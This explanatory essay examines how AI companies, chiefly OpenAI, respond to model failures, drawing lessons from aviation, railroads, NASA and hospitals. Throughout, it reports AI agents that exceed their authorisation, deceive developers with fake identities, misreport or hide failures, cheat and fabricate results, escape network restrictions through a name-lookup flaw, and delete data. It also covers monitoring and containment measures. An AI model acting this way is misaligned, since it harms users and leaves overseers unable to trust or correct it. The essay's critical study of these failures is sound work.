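The tests have clearly improved. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond what it is authorised to attack. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorisation 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

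Six days later, OpenAI corrected the model's system card, adding that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it had created fake identities to deceive developers.

That correction also partly fulfils the promise to explain limitations. But the launch post's small print included the note that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", that is, the best result across different amounts of reasoning. Fortune (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who found that the card didn't always explain its tests properly. OpenAI has disclosed less about smaller updates. For example, it made GPT-5 warmer without publishing sycophancy figures.

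Most of the six further promises in OpenAI's first explanation are too vague to check. OpenAI clearly kept its promise to offer several default personalities, but one of them, Nerdy, caused ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal* on how the model had become worse. It wasn't always truthful about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

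The two faults are worse together. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a customer database. The agent can't open one table, so it uses a password it finds in another folder, then reports that everything went smoothly. Because the user doesn't know what the agent did, they can't object to it or undo it.

GPT-6.1 Astra also improved on its predecessor by being less inclined to give up. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that keeping a model within the scope of its task trades off against stopping it from being lazy. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that this version "didn't quite meet the bar".

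Jain explained the decision, but OpenAI's leaders presumably made it, since they have final authority under the company's Preparedness Framework. It's less clear what standard applied. The framework's rules for stopping a release cover dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and don't appear to set an acceptable rate of dishonesty.

Cancelling GPT-6.1 set OpenAI back, but less than the word "cancelled" suggests. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the decision came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI said it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 was due.

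### A rule at work, or a reaction to the summer?

In May 2025 OpenAI named deception as a reason to block a launch, and 16 months later it blocked one partly over deception. One reading is that OpenAI kept its promise, which would mean the lesson of GPT-4o's flattery had become a rule the company followed.

Alternatively, OpenAI may have been reacting to its problems that summer. In July it had released GPT-5.6 Sol even though its own tests showed the model going beyond users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5. Staff had also seen Sol cheat on tasks and fabricate research results. OpenAI reasoned that the absolute rates were low. It had made the promise 14 months earlier and still released the model.

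The most important event between the two decisions was the Hugging Face incident, which became public later in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cites that incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the highest level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that it was also rewriting the framework.

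Then on 20 September, an agent training on a search task got round its network restrictions. It used a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, and it announced the end of GPT-6.1 Astra during that pause. Beaumont notes that AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement.

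The second reading fits the timing better, but both could be true, because safety staff are better able to stop a launch if the company has publicly promised to listen to them. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published GPT-6.1 Astra's scores, so outsiders can't tell whether it was much worse than Sol or the company had become stricter.

A more cynical explanation is that OpenAI wanted its models to sound excitingly dangerous. Jackson expected people to say this, but pointed out that investors had been responding badly to talk of safety problems. The faults also sound more like a careless employee's than a superintelligence's.

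### How GPT-6.2 Astra got through

GPT-6.2 Astra had more outside testing than the GPT-4o update, which had none that OpenAI has mentioned. SecureBio, a group that works on preventing pandemics, did the biological part. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it got access on 26 October and sent its first findings four days later. It had found that an early version, with the external filters switched off, rarely refused to help with evading the screening of dangerous orders. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every such request, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch.

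That is how testing is supposed to work, but the new models' results were less reassuring on dishonesty, one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. In the system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a report by The New Stack that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures.

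A decline in honesty therefore helped to stop one release but not the next. The second decline may have been smaller, or OpenAI may have decided that it mattered less without a second fault. OpenAI did disclose the problem, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate section on "blocker deception". Still, a promise to treat deception as launch-blocking means little if nobody outside the company knows how much deception would stop a launch.

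Comparing each model with the one before also allows small increases in misbehaviour to add up. If a company accepts a 10% increase seven times in a row, the last model will misbehave almost twice as often as the first (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). A fixed limit would prevent this. Mowshowitz objects that tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, so similar scores could hide worse behaviour.

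### The stricter requirements of November

OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November, the day after the launch. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises it in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI says it tightened its requirements for training, testing and release after the July incident. A model now passes through three stages and needs a safety review before moving to the next.

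1. In research, the model works in an environment cut off from the internet. OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment training to prevent harm by itself.
2. In internal deployment, staff use the model for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before this, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor.
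3. In external deployment, customers get the model. This stage adds more safety tests, a public system card and, for the most capable models, testing by outsiders.

If the evidence falls short of the standard, OpenAI may halt training or withhold the release. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and if people disagree, its internal safety group decides.

The September escape shows how well some of these measures worked. Monitors detected the agent within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work continued for about another two and a half hours. That seems hard to reconcile with the 30-minute rule OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face break-in, though this alert may not have been severe enough for the rule to apply. OpenAI now has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but in September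 the slow step was apparently giving the order. The company says it now halts the work automatically when a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

These are standing practices in that they cover every later frontier model, but they are OpenAI's own rules and it can change them. On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said it was still working on a framework to codify this.

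### Forecasting misbehaviour from old conversations

The most useful new test is probably deployment simulation, in which a new model rewrites the last answer in past ChatGPT conversations and another model labels any misbehaviour. OpenAI randomly samples conversations from people who let it train on their data, excluding any with images or sound. It then counts the labels to forecast how often the new model will misbehave. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted that 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would break its harassment policy.

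OpenAI also runs the simulation with the current model and compares the two results. The labelling model's mistakes and the quirks of the old conversations affect both simulations in much the same way, so the comparison is more reliable than either forecast alone.

To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and compared the results with what the model had actually written. For disallowed content, the median error across categories was a factor of 1.2. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of 12 or about 8.3. For misaligned behaviour, such as misreporting finished work, the median error was a factor of 1.5, which would give 15 or about 6.7.

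This check shows that the simulation can reproduce the behavior of a model already in use. Predicting a new model's behavior is harder because users' questions change over time. OpenAI couldn't fairly check the forecasts it made before GPT-5.5's release because it had since changed the method.

Rare behaviour is difficult to forecast because small counts vary a lot by chance. Suppose the labelling model finds a fault *a* times among the real answers and *b* times among an equal number of simulated ones. If the counts differ only by chance, their ratio will be within a factor of *e*^(1.645√(1/*a* + 1/*b*)) about nine times out of ten. With 10 cases of each, that factor is about 2.1, so a forecast could be double the real rate even if nothing is wrong with the method. With 1,000 of each, it is about 1.08.

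OpenAI also treats a difference between models as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. It doesn't adjust for the number of behaviours it compares, so among 20 behaviours that hadn't changed, about two would typically seem to have changed.

The method is bad at detecting problems that build up gradually, such as a new model slowly encouraging a delusion, because the new model writes only one reply in each conversation and the earlier ones come from the old model. For coding agents, OpenAI uses another model to imitate the files and tools the agent would have used. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.6 Sol to pick the real session out of a pair, Sol chose the simulated one 42% of the time. With a perfect imitation, it would do so 50% of the time, so this is quite good.

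Deployment simulation would have been a good test for the GPT-4o update because ChatGPT's flattery was common. If the old version flattered in 5% of answers and the new one in 10%, OpenAI would have found about 50 cases in 1,000 simulated conversations with the old version and about 100 in the same number with the new one, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The company could still use the method this way if it added flattery to the behaviours it looks for.

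OpenAI has used the method for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and in December its *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed the method among the company's main approaches. Judged by repeated use across releases, it is among the clearest changes in how OpenAI works. But it would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that no test of a finished model could have, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

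### How the other companies compare

The table is based on policies and test reports that six companies published between 2022 and 2026.

| Company | Public rules for behaviour | Public tests of behaviour | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model Spec | Deception, overstepping, emotional reliance | Leadership, advised by a safety group |
| Anthropic | Constitution | Sycophancy, deception, misuse of access | Chief executive and a designated safety officer |
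| Google | Guidelines for the Gemini app | Harmful content, tone, needless refusals | Internal review bodies |
| Microsoft | Responsible AI Standard, mainly for product teams | Mainly harmful content and unsupported claims | Executives in charge of AI governance |
| Meta | Nothing as detailed as the Model Spec | Framework of 2025 covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons | Senior managers |
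| xAI | Grok's system prompts | Lying under pressure, sycophancy | Not clear |

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the most about how their models should behave and how they actually behave. Publishing more also exposes a company to more criticism, so a short list of known faults at Google or Meta isn't evidence that their models are better.

xAI is the surprising case, because it has done what OpenAI hasn't and published a number. Under its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, a model must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. That is a very forgiving limit. According to xAI's model cards, Grok 4 lied 43% of the time and Grok 4.1 lied 49% of the time. The sycophancy score also rose, from 0.07 to 0.19, and xAI released Grok 4.1 anyway. A precise rule is easier to check than a vague one, but it can still be too weak to matter.

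The companies' rules for stopping a release mostly concern catastrophes. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of what it could do to other people's computers, not because it treated its users badly. GPT-6.1 Astra seems to be the only prominent case in which one of the six companies abandoned a planned release because the model was less honest and less obedient than the previous model.

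All six companies make the final decision internally. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the September decision but thinks it is negligent to depend on a company with strong financial reasons to release its best model. Competitors that are behind have even stronger reasons. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

The US government has already intervened informally in a model release. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with officials approving each customer's access. The concern was security, so this is a weak precedent for stopping a model that flatters or deceives people.

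A more modest idea is to put independent evaluators inside the labs. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that the heads of several leading AI companies have committed to hosting such evaluators with access like an employee's. The paper recommends that the evaluators look at how companies monitor their own agents and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They couldn't stop a release, but they could tell the public whether a lab was keeping its promises, which is the main thing missing from the record of the ten promises.

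### What the law requires companies to report

Three laws create duties to report serious incidents involving the most powerful models.

| Law | Models covered | Deadline for reporting | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
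| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |

SB 53 defines reportable incidents narrowly, limiting them to four types: harm from a catastrophic risk, injury or death after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

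The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, as one that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. Under the code of practice, companies have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI signed only its safety chapter and Meta refused to sign, but the Act applies to all six companies.

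The GPT-4o update came before any of these duties applied. Even if OpenAI released the same update today, California law almost certainly wouldn't require a report. Flattery isn't a loss of control in any ordinary sense, and nobody has linked the update to a disaster on that scale. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-4o, so it's unclear whether the model would count as a frontier model.

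In Europe, the update itself wouldn't count as a serious incident, but a death or psychotic breakdown it contributed to could. OpenAI would have to report such a case after learning of the model's role. A company that doesn't look for these cases would have little to report, and OpenAI wasn't looking for them in early 2025.

These laws therefore require labs to report harms but mostly not near misses. If a tester stopped a dangerously agreeable chatbot the day before its release, other labs could learn a good deal from that, but the tester's employer wouldn't have to tell anyone. Even reports made under SB 53 aren't public, and California will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

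Companies can also be slow to tell the people affected. OpenAI apparently took weeks to inform officials that its agents had gained access to Australian government medical data, according to Jackson.

SB 53 gives some promises legal force. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the Californian and European requirements. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* notes that the framework uses the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* leaves practices that go beyond the law to the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI made its promises about sycophancy in a blog post, outside both frameworks. A court could punish OpenAI if it misled customers about these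 promises, which the states suing it allege among other claims, but OpenAI can openly drop the promises at any time.

The lesson most clearly written into law concerns users in distress. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, a broad term that may well include ChatGPT. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. OpenAI had introduced break reminders voluntarily in August 2025. Where the law applies, operators can no longer remove them for known minors to keep them in the app longer.

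### Counting repeats in public

The stated purpose of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI, is to prevent repeat failures. Its founder, Sean McGregor, took the idea from aviation, where investigators' records of past crashes help engineers avoid the same faults. A developer planning a public chatbot can use the database to look up what happened with Tay.

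Measuring whether failures recur is much harder with the database. Its editors group reports by event and can file a very similar event involving the same system as a variant of an earlier incident, so a simple count of incidents can miss repeats. The news reports also rarely establish a technical cause, so a researcher could count recurring symptoms far more easily than recurring causes.

Apparently nobody has yet published a measure of how often a company's failures recur after it promises a fix. A researcher could record the date of each promise and the fault and models it covered, then count later incidents with the same fault and compare that count with how much people used each product. Companies would have to supply the usage figures. The researcher would also need to know which fixes the companies actually made, and the database seldom has that information because so few of its entries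 include an official response.

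## What makes a retrospective prevent the next failure?

Researchers have studied older industries, including airlines, railroads, rocket launches and drug development, to see whether organisations stop repeating their mistakes. These industries have long records of accidents, so researchers can check whether a company did better after a failure. The results suggest that organisations learn, but often learn too narrow a lesson or forget it after a few years.

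### Comparing different failures

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) analysed accidents and less serious incidents at US airlines from 1983 to 1997. It sorted the causes into 23 categories and measured how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years, giving recent years more weight. The index was −Σ*pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of causes in category *i*. An airline scored 0 for a year in which every cause was pilot error, and about 1.39 for a year in which the causes fell evenly into four categories.

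Airlines whose past accidents and incidents had more varied causes later had fewer of them, even after adjusting for the airline's size, age, profitability and number of past events. An increase of one standard deviation in the three-year score for variety of causes was associated with 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about four.

An airline executive gave the researchers an example of why variety might help. A pilot at the airline took off without de-icing the plane, and the ice caused an accident. Within a year, its mechanics forgot to replace the engine covers after a repair, and both engines lost oil in flight. Because the accidents were so different, the airline looked for what they had in common instead of blaming the pilot for one and the mechanics for the other. It found that everyone was hurrying because the company prized on-time departures.

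Airlines learned much less from repeated errors of one type, which reduced later errors of that type only among events with a single cause. The number of causes matters for AI too, because removing one bad reward may be enough to stop a model talking about goblins, but GPT-4o's flattery had several causes.

In the airline study, airlines whose accidents and incidents had varied causes also tended to have had many more of them, so it's hard to separate the effects of variety and experience. The effect was also absent among the largest carriers, which seemed to learn from the rest of the industry, new technology and regulation instead.

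### Learning from other companies

Railroads learned from each other too. Baum and Dahlin (2007) studied the accident costs of large US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001 in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*. When a railroad's accident rate was far from the level it aimed for, it benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads. Baum and Dahlin attribute this to companies refining what they already do when they perform about as well as expected, and looking elsewhere for ideas when they don't.

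Dahlin and Baum (2025) studied the same industry and period again in *My Accident or Yours?* and found that railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own, and that this learning came through outside agencies' recommendations and new regulations. A railroad that reads about a rival's derailment may not know what to change, but an agency that has investigated it can recommend a specific change.

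Even a specific lesson can stay inside the company that learned it. Haunschild and Sullivan recount that British Airways recommended changes to the Concorde's water deflector in 1995. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that Air France hadn't made them. In AI, Anthropic researchers helped publish a test for flattery 18 months before OpenAI released its flattering update without such a test.

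### The trouble with learning from success

*Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) compared what organisations learned from successful and failed rocket launches. It covered more than 4,600 launches between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, they kept 89% of what they had learned from failures, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stayed constant, they would have about 70% and 4% left after three years.

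These percentages come from a statistical model, since nobody can measure an organisation's knowledge directly. They may also overstate how much organisations learned from failure, because those that gave up after a failure had no later launches to count.

Madsen and Desai also found that organisations learned little from near misses. In University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai gives the example of the space shuttle. In October 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of Atlantis and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little about it. In January 2003 foam hit the wing of Columbia during its launch. The shuttle broke up on its way home, killing all seven people on board. This time investigators carried out a major inquiry and recommended 29 changes.

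A successful mission can therefore hide a bad process. Stockholm School of Economics' *How can individuals, groups and organizations learn from failure?* (2020) describes a research review in which Kristina Dahlin and colleagues draw this distinction. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024 may be an example. OpenAI chose it because users preferred it, although the company couldn't specify how the answers differed, and no scandal followed. In a retrospective at that point, OpenAI could have questioned the decision before the same reasoning led to a worse result. Uneventful operations are also worth studying because an industry with fewer accidents has fewer to learn from, according to Flight Safety Foundation (2022).

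### Challenger and Columbia

NASA had already lost a shuttle in 1986, when Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch because rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster joint. NASA redesigned the joint, which played no part in the loss of Columbia 17 years later. But the board that investigated Columbia found that NASA had misjudged the foam in much the same ways as it had misjudged the O-rings.

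Damage to the O-rings and damage from foam both violated the shuttle's design requirements. After the first incident of each kind, engineers decided the shuttle could tolerate the damage. Later damage looked normal because it resembled damage the shuttle had already survived, and each safe landing seemed to justify another flight. Over time NASA accepted worse damage and treated it as less urgent. In the month before Challenger's last flight, NASA marked the O-ring problem closed in its reporting system. After foam struck Atlantis, it postponed the deadline for dealing with the foam until after Columbia's flight.

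Safe landings were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If a fault destroyed a shuttle on one flight in 30, ten flights with that fault would all return safely about 71% of the time ((29/30)¹⁰).

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked three times for pictures of the damaged wing, but managers never obtained any. The engineers in effect had to prove that the shuttle was in danger, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. Some didn't press harder because they feared ridicule. NASA had made many changes after Challenger to help warnings reach the top, but management had gradually undone them under pressure to cut costs and keep to schedule.

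An AI lab can drift in the same way if it compares each model's misbehaviour only with the previous model's. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, adopted after its agents broke into Hugging Face, is better because it puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue after a severe alert.

### How organisations forget

Researchers also drew on the two shuttle disasters for a theory to test on drug companies. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) argue in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* that a serious error makes a company focus more on safety and less on other goals, but that this effect weakens and new errors follow.

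UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) describes a study of 146 drug companies, 48 of which had a serious error between 1997 and 2004, the sort that can force a company to withdraw a drug or add a prominent warning to its label. Afterwards, those companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more and published more articles about new trials, but their caution then faded. Patents and articles are only rough signs of managers' priorities, and some return to innovation is healthy, since patients also need new drugs.

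Staff turnover, new executives, nervous investors and even success can make a company forget a failure. In *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?* (Becker's Hospital Review), Polidoro says that the public moves on, while the company's early success in preventing a repeat gives it a false sense of security.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2025 partly fits this pattern. In May it promised to give testers' doubts more weight, and by October the head of ChatGPT was pressing staff to win more daily users. But OpenAI was still working on safety, and that October it also improved ChatGPT's answers to people in distress.

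Other lessons never reach management. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) describes 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, nearly all chosen for their excellent nursing. The researchers saw 194 failures, mostly problems such as missing supplies or information. For 93% of the problems, the nurses did only what they needed to continue caring for the patient. One nurse ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit, which could then have run short. Only 7% of responses drew anyone's attention to the underlying cause.

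The nurses were dedicated and capable, but they had little time, and 70% of those interviewed believed their manager expected them to cope alone. Coping took about 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Tucker and Edmondson argue that managers who want their hospital to learn should prefer a "noisy complainer", who fixes the immediate problem and also reports it, to an employee who copes without bothering anyone.

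Software engineers use workarounds too, and these can hide a fault for months, as a workaround at Anthropic did before the company's 2025 bugs. OpenAI's security team also patched the package store before the Hugging Face break-in, when the leaders responsible still didn't know about the agents' message board.

### Blameless postmortems and their limits

Google tries to make it safe and routine to report problems. It decides in advance which events require a postmortem, including any data loss and any failure its monitoring missed, and anyone with a stake in an incident can request one. The writer assumes that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had, then asks why that information was incomplete or wrong.

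An engineer's update at Google once took down a critical service for four minutes. The engineer quickly reversed it, explained the incident at a company meeting, and received two bonuses and applause. Google also has new engineers re-enact old incidents. It credits its approach with fewer outages but gives no figures.

Blaming someone can end an inquiry too early. Haunschild and Sullivan note that once an airline has fired or replaced the pilot, people tend to assume the problem is gone. In February 2025 xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee for an unapproved change to Grok's prompt, and three months later it had to explain another unapproved change.

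But assuming that everyone acted correctly on the information they had can also hide the problem. OpenAI's managers knew about their testers' doubts before they released the flattering update. Reviewers who looked only for missing information could recommend a flattery test without asking why return visits had counted for so much, or who had decided that they should.

Shared responsibility can have the same effect. Before each shuttle launch, every responsible party signed an approval, and the Columbia board concluded that this in effect made nobody accountable. The board blamed NASA's organisation for much of what happened but insisted that individuals were still responsible for their actions.

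Aviation's compromise is a "just culture", which protects people who make honest mistakes but not those who are reckless or deliberately break important rules. An aviation expert interviewed for *Managing Failure* (2025) stresses that this culture is important for learning. An AI company could do the same by publishing which executive role approved a launch, what warnings that person had and which targets they were trying to meet. It wouldn't need to name a junior employee who made a mistake.

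### Investigators and near misses

A company isn't well placed to judge its own executives, which is one reason aviation has independent investigators. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board is separate from the aviation regulator. It can compel people to provide evidence, and it publishes its findings. It can't order an airline or manufacturer to change anything, but the government must formally answer the board's recommendations to the regulator.

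Aviation also collects reports of accidents that nearly happened. In 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

Two years later NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. Its staff remove identifying details, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. Because the reports are voluntary, they're better for discovering hazards than for measuring how common those hazards are.

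Researchers have started to apply similar methods to AI. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, from 2025, groups causes into the system, such as its training; its surroundings, such as its task and tools; and the agent's own errors of understanding or judgement. At PocketOS, the agent wrongly decided to delete a storage volume, but it could do so only because someone had left a powerful access key where the agent could find it. An investigator who looked only at the agent's decision would probably recommend more training and might miss the simpler remedy of a less powerful key.

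The 2026 investigation at OpenAI by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt is closer to a crash investigation. The outsiders reached a different conclusion about the agents' motive from the one OpenAI had first announced. OpenAI had the same transcripts, so the outsiders' advantage may have been that they were less attached to the first explanation.

### Six tests of a retrospective

These findings suggest six tests for a company's account of a failure:

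1. **Decision:** The company explains the human decision that let the fault through, as well as the fault itself. NASA fixed the joint after Challenger but went on making the same kind of decision.
2. **Missed checks:** It explains why its tests and reviews didn't catch the fault, or why someone overruled them.
3. **Stop rule:** It adds a check that can stop a release or a training run, and says what result would do so.
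4. **Wider search:** It looks for the same weakness in its other products and past incidents, as the airline did after its two accidents.
5. **Outside check:** It publishes enough, or gives outsiders enough access, for them to verify the changes.
6. **Report back:** It later publishes what it changed and whether the changes worked, preferably after the public has lost interest.

The table shows how eleven of the accounts do on these tests. "Partly" means that a promise is vague or applies to only one product, or that the evidence is incomplete.

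| Account | Decision | Missed checks | Stop rule | Wider search | Outside check | Report back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft on Tay, 2016 | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Microsoft on Bing, 2023 | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Google on Gemini's images, 2024 | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Google on AI Overviews, 2024 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
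| OpenAI on flattery, May 2025 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| xAI on "white genocide", May 2025 | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| xAI on antisemitic posts, July 2025 | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Anthropic on three bugs, 2025 | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Anthropic on Claude Code, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| OpenAI on goblins, 2026 | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
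| OpenAI on Hugging Face, 2026 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Some of these ratings are debatable. OpenAI's goblin account passes the outside check because anyone can count goblins in a model's answers, but that is much easier to verify than whether managers now listen to testers. The stop rule on flattery gets only "partly" because OpenAI never gave a limit. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI specified how long staff have to show that an alarm is false, and in November it published more about its new rules and a further escape.

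The companies do best at explaining missed checks and worst at reporting back. This fits the research on forgetting, since a company has the most reason to write about a failure when customers are angry and little reason to remind them of it a year later.

A company can publish a good retrospective and still repeat the failure. Anthropic explained in 2025 why its checks had missed problems that users noticed, then had a similar problem with Claude Code the next spring. Google explained little about Gemini's historical pictures, yet that fault seems not to have caused another scandal. Nobody has tested whether AI companies that meet more of these standards repeat fewer failures, and eleven cases are too few to settle it.

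### Where aviation is a poor guide

AI has far fewer well-documented failures than aviation, and they are much harder to compare. Haunschild and Sullivan could look for patterns in 1,781 yearly records from airlines that had recently had an accident or incident. US regulations also define an accident as an event that causes death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. In AI, a chatbot that praises a bad business plan and an agent that deletes a database have little in common except that both use a language model.

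Models also change much faster than aircraft. An airliner can fly for decades, so a repair to one part stays useful. GPT-4o changed several times during its roughly 15 months as ChatGPT's default. A lesson about who can overrule testers still applies to the next model, by which time a lesson about one reward signal may be out of date.

AI companies have an advantage over airlines in investigating failures because they can rerun an old model thousands of times with one detail changed, which nobody can do with a crash. Anthropic did something similar when it removed lines from Claude Code's prompt one by one to find which had done harm. This works only if the lab keeps its old models and records.

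Competition probably makes it harder to share lessons from failures in AI than in aviation. Airlines compete too, but many fly the same aircraft, so a warning about a part can help them all. A crash can also make passengers nervous about every airline. An AI company that explains in detail how its training went wrong may reveal valuable methods to competitors.

AI failures also have no investigator with powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt needed OpenAI's permission and had to accept its limits on what they could examine. Courts can force a company to hand over evidence, but because lawsuits are about liability, the company has a reason to admit as little as possible.
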